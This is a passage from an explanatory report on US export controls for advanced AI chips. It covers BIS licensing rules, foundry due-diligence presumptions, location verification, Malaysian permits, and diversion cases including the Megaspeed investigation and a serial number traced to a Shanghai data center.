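The restriction on weights bars a buyer that rents out computing power from transferring the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not named in the license, unless BIS authorizes it. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, publishes the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the condition would prevent it from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s.

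An exporter can send its certifications with the application or promise to send them before shipping. If it does neither, BIS presumes denial. BIS expected 100 more applications a year and estimated that they would take an extra 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes each, which seems too low for an application that includes a customer list.

BIS would have much better evidence about the chips than about who was using them, because much of the information about users would have to come from the buyer. BIS plans to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule does not require the buyer to admit inspectors or keep usage logs. Safeguard plans commonly required supercomputer buyers to do both.

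### What the United States licensed and Nvidia shipped

The United States approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters, as cited by Financial Express. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China from its Hopper series, which includes the H200. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that this was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason.

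China's government had also delayed the trade. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the previous few months.

The sales figure cannot account for all the chips in Hong Kong. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server was on offer in mainland China for more than $900,000 by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. At the earlier price, around $37,500 per chip including the rest of the server, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. This very rough estimate is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 chips each and is far below 600,000.

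Nvidia may have sold the other chips in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as revenue, or they may have reached Hong Kong in some other way. The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an exporter would have needed a license to send the chips there. If exporters sent all 600,000 under the January rule, American users must have received at least 1.2 million H200s.

Even a cluster of 10,000 H200s has about 13 times the aggregate TPP at which the November 2026 rule begins to restrict rented computing. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in about 290 days.

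### Who documents whom

The table compares the May 2025 documents, the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain, and the January 2026 rule.

| | May 2025 documents | Gulf approvals | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides information about whom | The data center tells its supplier about itself and its cloud customers | G42 and Humain have reporting duties, with details unpublished | The buyer tells the exporter about its remote customers, and the exporter tells BIS |
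| Proof | Signed statements, ideally confirmed by a visit or audit | Unpublished | Certifications, sales data, a customer list, descriptions of security and customer checks, and a lab certificate |
| Result of missing proof | A possible red flag | Unpublished | BIS presumes that it will deny the license |
| Result of a false statement | Depends on what the supplier knew and whether the sale needed a license | A false license application makes the license void; other consequences unpublished | A false application or supporting document makes the license void |

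Suppose the Malaysian operator falsely attests in 2025 that it trains no models for Chinese companies. The supplier can't lose its license for the sale, because the sale didn't need one. If the supplier had no reason to doubt the statement, it probably lacked the knowledge that part 744 requires. BIS could still act against the operator, including by adding it to the Entity List. A lie that hid a Chinese parent company would put the supplier at greater risk, because the sale would then have needed a license. Morgan Lewis notes that controls based on the item can apply regardless of what the seller knew.

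Under the January rule, the exporter itself submits the buyer's information to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when applying for a license. If the buyer has hidden a military customer, the exporter may find that its license was never valid. The maximum penalty for illegal exports is twice the value of the shipments. In February 2026, BIS announced that Applied Materials would pay that maximum, $252 million, for illegally exporting chip-making equipment to China. For $1 billion of H200s, the maximum would be $2 billion.

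## Proving where chips were made and where they are, 2025 to 2026

The licenses for China and the Gulf depend heavily on what buyers say about their own customers, but some facts about the chip itself are easier to check. A foundry knows which process it used to make a chip, and a server can measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. Since January 2025, US officials and lawmakers have sought more evidence of this kind about who designed a chip, whether it was made lawfully and which country it is in.

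### Chips that a foundry must presume are controlled

A foundry such as Taiwan's TSMC uses a designer's plans to make pieces of silicon called dies. The foundry or a separate company then packages one or more dies into a finished chip. Before shipping, the foundry has to know whether the chip exceeds BIS's limits, and until 2025 it relied largely on the designer's description.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this was inadequate. A designer could understate a chip's performance, and its contract might prohibit the foundry from examining the design file. Performance can be hard for engineers to judge even with the file. An existing red flag covered chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds data to a processor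 quickly. But BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed its limits. A customer could also order dies that did not trigger the red flag and pay another company to package several together.

From 31 January 2025, foundries and packaging companies had to start from the opposite assumption. If a logic chip uses the "16/14 nanometer" manufacturing process or a more advanced one, they must presume that it is a data center chip under ECCN 3A090.a. This covers a great many ordinary phone processors. The January rule gave companies three ways to overcome the presumption:

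- The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For chips without HBM, BIS planned to raise the limit to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

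Nobody literally counts the transistors. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimeter. Suppose the process fits 90 million and the die measures 300 square millimeters:

90 million × 300 = 27 billion

A chip with one such die is under the limit, but a chip with two has 54 billion transistors and is well over it, so whoever packages the chip has to make the attestation.

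Overcoming the presumption lets the foundry classify an approved designer's chips by their actual specifications. Powerful chips are still controlled. Nvidia is an approved designer, for example, but its H100 is a 3A090.a chip because of its performance.

Transistor count is only a rough guide to computing power, since a phone processor uses many of its transistors for graphics, cameras and radio. But a foundry can calculate the count without relying on the customer's word, and BIS considered a chip below the limit "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip.

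### Approved and authorized designers

BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Tesla and the payments company Block, and 24 approved packaging companies. US agencies had reviewed their ownership, export history and ability to prevent diversion, among other things. Other companies can apply by submitting similar information and signing a commitment to follow the rules. They must promptly report any important change. A company cannot apply if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. BIS reasoned that such companies might face heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

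Authorized designers were exempt from that review. A designer qualified if it was headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of close US partners, and had no parent company from a restricted country. It also had to give the foundry certain information to pass on to BIS.

The foundry collects this information on a vetting form. The questions cover whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it or any other party matches a US screening list, and whether there are warning signs, such as a party that seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" is a red flag. Every quarter the foundry sends BIS the forms and the names and quantities of the 3A090.a chips it has sold for each authorized designer. Only a few foundries can make such chips, so BIS can learn about many designers from a few reports.

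A front company in a friendly country might still pass if it had a believable business and hidden owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to deal with this by requiring authorized designers to apply for approval from 13 April 2026 and letting them keep their status for only 180 days while officials considered the application. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. So for almost two years, the government's knowledge of these designers came mainly from the foundries' forms.

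### What changed for designers in November 2026

Under the January 2025 rule, a Chinese company could still have a phone processor made in Taiwan. If the processor had 15 billion transistors and an approved company packaged it, that company's attestation was enough to overcome the presumption.

According to the National Law Review, in November 2026 BIS closed both attestation routes to designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five countries for which BIS had just introduced a license requirement. Foundries have to check location and parentage separately, so a design company in Malaysia is not exempt because its parent is foreign.

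| Designer of a chip below the transistor limit | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | Attestation by the foundry or an approved packaging company is enough | The foundry must treat the chip as controlled and needs a license to ship it to China |
| Malaysian company | Attestation is enough | BIS must approve the designer, or the chip counts as controlled |
| Japanese company | Authorized status or attestation is enough | No change, though authorized status now depends on an application after 31 December |

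BIS also now requires a foundry or packaging company to get a license to ship an advanced 3A090.a chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight point out that this causes immediate difficulty for designers in Israel. Israel is outside Country Groups A:1 and A:5, so an Israeli company cannot be authorized and must be approved instead. Without approval, its chips would need a license even if they were going straight from Taiwan to a customer in Germany.

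The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the purpose as overseeing companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. This aim is reasonable, because a Chinese company that can have its own AI chip made in Taiwan has less need to smuggle or rent Nvidia's. But the burden falls partly on companies that don't make AI chips. A start-up in Malaysia with a television processor now needs the US government's approval, while one in Japan with the same product can use an attestation.

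TSMC has responded quickly by halting some Chinese orders for chips at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer gets a US license, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers will mostly have to use older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said it was aware of the rules and would comply where they applied.

The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held shipments to non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance. TSMC has not confirmed this. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the rule affected chips for smartphones and self-driving cars and would delay many Asian start-ups. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* presents the 16/14-nanometer presumption as new, but foundries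 have worked under it since January 2025, and the disruption comes from the loss of the easiest ways around it.

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported concern in South Korea for Samsung's foundry and local packaging companies. The approved-packager route had let chipmakers quickly process orders from designers in other countries, but it also gave Chinese companies a possible way to order through shell companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises designers and foundries to consider raising their concerns with BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

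### Huawei's chips and General Prohibition 10

Foundry checks come too late for chips already made unlawfully, but a broader EAR rule, General Prohibition 10, still covers them. Nobody may sell, buy, finance, store, transport, use or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. This applies even to people who had no part in the violation. If the Malaysian operator learns that its supplier smuggled a rack of servers, it cannot lawfully keep using them without permission from BIS, and a repair company that knows the history cannot lawfully fix them.

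On 13 May 2025 BIS applied this prohibition to advanced chips designed by Chinese companies, naming Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but soon replaced this with a warning about the risks of using them. The warning was more accurate, because the guidance set out a presumption, which a buyer could in principle rebut.

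To do so, the buyer should confirm with its supplier that BIS had authorized both the transfer of the technology for producing the chip from the designer to the foundry and the transfer of the finished chip from the foundry to the designer or another supplier. A company in Brazil that wanted a few Ascend servers would need evidence of licenses obtained years earlier for transactions between two Chinese companies. BIS made an exception for people who acquire a chip solely to analyze or test its technical capabilities.

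The presumption depends on several facts. A chip that a Chinese company designs and makes in China comes under the EAR only if its production depended on American technology, software or equipment in ways the regulations specify. BIS argued in its January 2025 rule that making chips that exceed the rule's performance limits without American tools is "extremely challenging". Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and under rules from 2020 a foundry that uses American equipment generally needs a license to make chips for Huawei.

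The evidence is strong for some Ascend chips. In 2024 the research company TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, which uses American equipment and had said it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. For chips made by SMIC, China's largest foundry, the presumption is still reasonable, because SMIC built its advanced production lines with a good deal of American equipment. The presumption would be weaker for a line that used only Chinese tools and software. Building such a line is "extremely challenging" but not impossible, and Chinese companies have a strong reason to try.

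General Prohibition 10 also requires knowledge. Unlike BIS's general warnings about diversion, this guidance names particular products and explains why BIS thinks they were made unlawfully. A buyer who has read it and orders an Ascend 910C anyway would have trouble denying awareness of a high probability that the chip was made unlawfully.

Asking for the proof is also risky. On 21 May 2025 China's Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who carried out or assisted with the American measures might violate China's law against foreign sanctions. A company with operations in both countries could face legal trouble in the United States for buying the chips and in China for refusing them. Huawei also has little reason to hand over records that might show it had no license. A careful buyer outside China can probably only avoid the chips.

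### Measuring distance by response time

A chip that left the factory lawfully can still end up in the wrong country. Inspectors can visit and check serial numbers, as American officials once did with supercomputers, but visits are slow and the owner can move the machines afterwards. Location verification would let the chip itself provide some evidence of where it is.

A trusted server whose location is known sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures the time taken. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time sets a maximum distance:

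maximum distance = signal speed × response time ÷ 2

The division by two is necessary because the signal travels there and back. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 6 milliseconds from a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur:

200 × 6 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometers

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there through fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if part of the route used radio, which travels at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, the chip could be at most 900 kilometers from Singapore, so it is not in China.

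The chip might still be in Singapore or Indonesia, since parts of both are also within 600 kilometers of the server. Using more servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them, but response times will not reliably distinguish two buildings on either side of a border.

Indirect cables and busy networks add delay, which makes the calculated maximum distance larger than the true distance. A chip in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection might take 40 milliseconds to reply, which is too slow to prove that it is outside China. The errors always overstate the distance. Although someone who moves the chip to Shenzhen can slow its replies, they cannot make them arrive sooner.

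A smuggler's simplest other option is to disconnect the chip, so a useful scheme has to treat a missing response as a reason to investigate. This could cause trouble for honest customers who keep sensitive computers off the internet. Someone with enough skill and money might also extract the chip's secret key and use it to make a device in Malaysia impersonate the chip. That would probably be too much trouble for a few servers, but perhaps not for a whole data center if one method worked on every chip.

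Location verification would also do nothing about rented computing, because the Malaysian operator's chips are exactly where they should be.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version the same month. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips and products containing them before anyone exports them or moves them between or within foreign countries. A company with a license or other authorization would have to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached a different user, or had been tampered with. Commerce would also study further security features and could later require some of them.

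The Act is still a proposal. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

Nvidia has built some of the technology without being required to. In December 2025 it described optional software for customers to monitor their chips, including their approximate location. The software estimates location from how long chips take to communicate with Nvidia's servers, and uses security features in the chips to confirm that the replies are genuine. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips, which have better features for this purpose than the older Hopper chips.

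The software should help honest data center operators keep track of their equipment or show a supplier that nothing has moved, but a smuggler would not install it. It could become more useful for export controls if suppliers made it a condition of sale and treated a refusal as a red flag.

Nvidia has objected to mandatory controls in its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that hidden access or a "kill switch" that disabled chips remotely would give hackers a weakness to exploit. Some American politicians had proposed such features. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking. Such controls could reduce Nvidia's sales, because a foreign bank or government may not buy chips that it believes the American government can track or disable.

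The objection is much stronger against a kill switch than against a location check. For a location check, the server needs only a signed reply and a time, not access to the customer's data or the ability to stop its work. But any software that accepts outside messages gives attackers something else to probe, and a central record of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence agencies. Customers would also have to trust that later updates would not add more intrusive functions. Publishing the code and letting outsiders test it would help with that last problem, and storing only the country and date of each check would make the record less dangerous if it leaked.

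### Malaysia's permits and disclosure plan

Malaysia has used its customs and trade laws to address the same problem. On 14 July 2025 its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moving them through Malaysia to another country, would immediately need a permit. The ministry relied on a provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on Malaysia's control list. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the item.

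The permit rule lets Malaysian officials use Malaysian law to stop a shipment leaving for China, without waiting for an American case. But it depends on the exporter declaring the goods correctly, and a smuggler who labels AI servers as ordinary computers will not apply for a permit.

In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers would also have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Officials could then compare the two figures. For example, 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers draw up to about 10 megawatts when busy. An operator that had imported that many but used only 2 megawatts for months would have to explain whether the servers were idle, not yet installed or no longer there.

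Low power use has many innocent explanations, and a smuggler could fill the racks with older machines that use as much electricity. The comparison is still useful because the electricity supplier keeps its own records of what it delivered, so the operator cannot easily invent that figure. The disclosures might also help Malaysian buyers, because when BIS decides on license applications for Malaysia, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country works with US enforcement officials.

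## Diversion cases and what the customer paperwork caught

Buyers who plan to send AI servers to China have to tell the supplier that the servers are going somewhere more acceptable. They usually do this in an end-user statement or a line in the purchase documents, much like those an honest buyer would sign. Since 2025, prosecutors in Singapore and the United States have taken several such buyers to court. The largest known investigation is into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that Nvidia knew well. US prosecutors had announced no charges in that investigation by late November 2026.

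### Three fraud charges in Singapore

On 27 February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. According to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*, two Singaporeans, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Alan Wei Zhaolun, allegedly told a supplier in 2024 that the servers would go only to the "authorised ultimate consignee of end users". Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly told a different supplier in 2023 that the end user would be a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

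That name might make a salesperson hesitate, but the company had existed since January 2021, and AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips* describes an archived website that mentioned network equipment, data centers and computing equipment. A supplier that looked the company up in 2023 would probably have found a business that fitted the order. The supplier could then have relied on the customer's word under BIS's know-your-customer procedure, provided nothing else looked strange.

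The servers came from two American companies, Dell and Super Micro, and went through Singapore to Malaysia. In March 2025 Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that investigators did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. The police began investigating after an anonymous tip, which did not come from any government, and then raided 22 locations. In his account, Shanmugam did not credit the suppliers' own checks.

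The alleged false statements did not stop the sales, but they gave Singapore grounds to prosecute. Although Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, lying to a supplier about the end user can be fraud there, even when the shipment itself needs no Singaporean permission. The men face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

Proving the lie is harder, because the police have to trace where the servers went. To do that, they needed records from the American supplier and from the countries the servers passed through. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that the home affairs ministry complained of only "limited cooperation" from Super Micro. Singapore had also asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September 2025, but had received little. By July 2026, Singapore had charged four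 individuals and companies with offenses that included fraud over server purchases.

A supplier can also check after delivery. Fortune (2025) cites a report that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and verify that they still had their servers. This is a better test than a signature because the customer has to show the servers. It only works while the supplier has some leverage over the customer, such as when the customer wants another order or needs repairs.

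### Prosecutions in the United States

By 17 November 2026, American prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). Willfully exporting the chips without a required license is itself a crime, so prosecutors do not have to show that anyone deceived a supplier. The supplier's paperwork is still useful evidence of what the buyer wanted the supplier to believe.

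The Wire China (2026) used court documents from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation the Justice Department announced in December 2025, to trace an order from a company called Hao Global. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global, another company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu, acting for Hao Global, paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, the circuit boards that hold the chips. Together they carried 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, beginning with 32 baseboards.

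The deposit was less than 3% of the price and had come from someone else. Lenovo could see who paid it, but the earlier transfer was in the banks' records, not in an ordinary customer file. Asking where Hao Global would get the other $54.1 million might have revealed more than asking about its end user. The Wire China also found evidence of Fortune Global's ownership in regulatory filings by one of its suppliers, which described the company as a subsidiary of a company named Shengda. Shengda did not respond to the publication's questions.

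If Lenovo delivered such an order inside the United States, the sale would not be an export. The buyer would need the license later, when sending the chips abroad. A domestic supplier still cannot legally make the sale if it knows the buyer will export the chips illegally, but it has fewer occasions to ask about this than a supplier filling in an export declaration.

Another case shows how a customer file can mislead from the start. Court records described by Fortune (2026) contain messages from March 2024 between Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive in New York, and a business partner, Stanley Yi Zheng. Kelly had allegedly drafted a pitch for partners who could find buyers for Nvidia chips in China or supply a front company. Zheng allegedly replied within half an hour, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", and told Kelly to delete those lines. If the allegation is true, the best evidence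 was in a private WeChat conversation that no supplier's compliance team would have seen.

*Trump to decide if China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip* (Combs, 2025) reports the indictment of two American citizens and two Chinese citizens living in the United States, who allegedly exported about 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips during 2024 and 2025 and received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. According to the Justice Department, none of them ever applied for a license, so BIS had no application to check. The 400 chips would fill only 50 eight-chip servers, few enough to look like an ordinary business purchase.

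### Megaspeed and its Chinese customer

Megaspeed International rents out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Alice Huang, who later became its chief executive, helped create the company in 2023 from the overseas subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Nvidia soon made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. Customs records analyzed by Bloomberg show that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing about 136,000 chips, which made it Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

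Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, which carries Bloomberg's account, notes that these purchases were worth more than a thousand times Megaspeed's cash balance in the year it was founded. Megaspeed has not disclosed where all the money came from, but some came from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. In January 2024 Megaspeed signed a service agreement with Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. That June Apex made a prepayment of up to nearly $474 million, for which Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as collateral. Megaspeed's recorded imports of Nvidia chips began within a week of the payment.

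A person close to Alibaba described the money as essentially a deposit. Cloud companies of this type usually wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips, so the arrangement was not unusual. Nvidia reportedly introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022, before the first controls on AI chips.

Renting to Alibaba differed from diverting chips because such rentals were then widely thought lawful. *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a New York Times investigation from October 2025 reposted by World Trade Scanner, was a little more cautious, describing remote service to customers in China as not necessarily illegal but potentially unlawful if a company provided it on behalf of a Chinese company.

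The smuggling investigation concerns whether some of the chips were physically sent to China. Megaspeed denies this and any other wrongdoing. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

A truthful end-user statement would not have stopped the rental business, because Megaspeed could have named itself as the end user, like the Malaysian operator in the earlier example. Apex had signed its agreement five months before the first recorded imports, so a supplier might have learned more by asking who was paying for the servers than by asking who would own them.

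### Nvidia's count

Nvidia teams visited the data centers of Megaspeed, a customer, and saw only a few thousand Blackwell-generation chips, according to inventory details that Bloomberg obtained and Crypto News Navigator relayed. More than half of the 136,000 imported chips, or more than 68,000, were Blackwells. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing from the data centers.

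A full review would have to work out:

unexplained chips = imported − installed − in storage − lawfully sold to others

The published accounts give the first number and a rough idea of the second for Blackwell chips. Without the other two, the gap is a reason to investigate but not evidence of smuggling. New data centers often wait for electricity or cooling, and their operators have to store the servers in the meantime. However, most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months, which is a long time to leave expensive hardware unused.

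In October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that the company had counted every chip deployed at Megaspeed, according to Observer. This does not settle the question either, because the count could be accurate and still omit chips that were never deployed.

Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections and reviews involving BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* notes that the parties Megaspeed cited have not publicly confirmed this. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the ministry had not investigated Speedmatrix and had received no evidence that it had broken Malaysian law. The minister's statement offers limited reassurance because Malaysia only began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025.

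### Seventeen months without a listing

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

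Singapore's police had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone elsewhere. The home affairs ministry says it learned of American interest in the company only on the day of the BIS visit, 24 June. For about four months, then, the two governments were investigating the same customer without telling each other.

In February 2026 the Singaporean police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses related to the possible false declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in Megaspeed and barred her from returning. Their investigations into the company and six other people continue.

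The "no sell" list may not have stopped the supply. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the partisan outlet RedState, quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls. McGuire said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia listed it, and asked whether the ban covered the subsidiaries Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The customs records support his first point, since they show another batch of Blackwells arriving in November 2025.

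Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and server makers, according to Tom's Hardware. So if Nvidia refused to deal with Megaspeed directly, it would achieve little unless those companies refused too. A distributor that checked Megaspeed's name against the US government's screening list would have found no match, because Commerce had not yet put the company on the Entity List.

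Axios reported that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act since autumn 2025, and that Lutnick had resisted because he feared increasing trade tensions with China. On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had favored a listing for months. The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls* quotes him as saying, "But Commerce has the pen." The Commerce Department denied that a reported conversation about Megaspeed between Bessent and Lutnick had taken place, but that denial did not address whether the departments disagreed about the listing.

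Accounts also differ on how the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, summarizes a New York Times report that Commerce's investigation stopped in 2025 and passed to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and cited a senior Commerce official's approval. Commerce officials responded that the senior official had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in their work. According to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*, Lutnick has agreed to testify before a Senate committee on 10 December.

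Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, resigned on 12 November amid reports of an affair with her, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, as Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports.

On that same day, 17 months after the BIS visit, Commerce added Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes Commerce's reason, the "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. The listing was not a finding that any of them had diverted a chip. Because the standard was this low, Commerce did not have to wait until prosecutors could prove a crime, which makes the delay harder to explain. However, outsiders do not know how strong Commerce's evidence was in June 2025.

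BIS now presumes it will refuse license applications to supply the listed companies. McGuire argued that this would have little effect on Nvidia chips, because they are made in Taiwan and Commerce had not extended the listing to additional foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports, however, that a separate worldwide rule already brings advanced chips under the EAR wherever they are made. That seems right for the most important chips here, but the omission may still let Megaspeed buy some less powerful ones.

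### A serial number in a loan document

In November 2026 Bloomberg found much more direct evidence that restricted hardware had reached China. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from a bank and offered its equipment as collateral. The lender's filing gave the serial number of a server rack at a data center in Shanghai. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed it as a GB300 NVL72 made by Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan. The rack contains 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips.

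The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* adds that a second company described a server with Blackwell chips at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. It seems unlikely that the company pledged equipment it did not have, since the serial number was real and matched the right product.

The filing did not show who had sent the rack to China. Gigabyte would not tell Bloomberg who first bought it or when, and said its transactions complied with applicable law. The site is connected to Megaspeed, which used pictures of the site in a 2024 investor presentation without saying it was in China. Shanghai Shuoyao has described itself as one of Megaspeed's service providers and called the relationship ordinary commercial cooperation. But Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg has no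 evidence that Megaspeed diverted the chips there.

Gigabyte presumably has an invoice for that rack, and perhaps an end-user statement. These could identify the first buyer within minutes, and investigators could then ask that buyer where the rack went. Customer paperwork is often more useful for tracing a diverted chip once it has been found than for preventing the diversion. The EAR's record-keeping rules therefore matter even if the supplier was completely deceived during the sale.

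The loan filing was also more reliable than a statement to a supplier because a lender that may have to seize a server wants its real serial number, which gives the borrower a good reason to provide it. Similarly, Bloomberg learned about Apex's prepayment from documents at Singapore's company registry and about the size of Megaspeed's purchases from customs records. Suppliers could make more use of such records, although the Shanghai filing appeared long after anyone could have refused the sale.

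### What inspectors can count

BIS's visit to Megaspeed in June 2025 came about a year after the company's first recorded imports. Checking a customer of that size properly would be a big job. If all 136,000 chips imported by November 2025 were in eight-chip servers, there would be 17,000 machines. An inspector who read one serial number a minute would need:

17,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 283 hours

That is about seven working weeks at a single customer, before travel between data centers in two countries. Larger racks would reduce the number of machines, and inspectors can check a sample instead. A random sample would quickly show whether half the servers were missing. It would be much less likely to reveal the loss of 50 servers, roughly the number in the A100 indictment, from a total of 17,000. Suppose an inspector picks 100 servers at random from the full list. The chance that none of the missing 50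 is among them is about:

(1 − 50 ÷ 17,000)^100 ≈ 75%

Inspectors would also have to choose the sample themselves from import or sales records. If they checked only the servers the operator showed them, they would mostly be confirming the operator's own list. The joint statement on Megaspeed does not mention how many servers the agents counted or whether they compared them with Nvidia's sales records.

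Automatic location checks could save much of this labor, but neither method would have exposed Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba.

The Justice Department's joint statement with Commerce describes an 18-fold increase in export-control penalties over the Biden administration. This increase is weak evidence of how many AI data centers BIS can inspect, because the statement gives no underlying amounts, the figure covers all kinds of goods, and penalties come from cases that officials have already found.

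### Estimates of diverted chips

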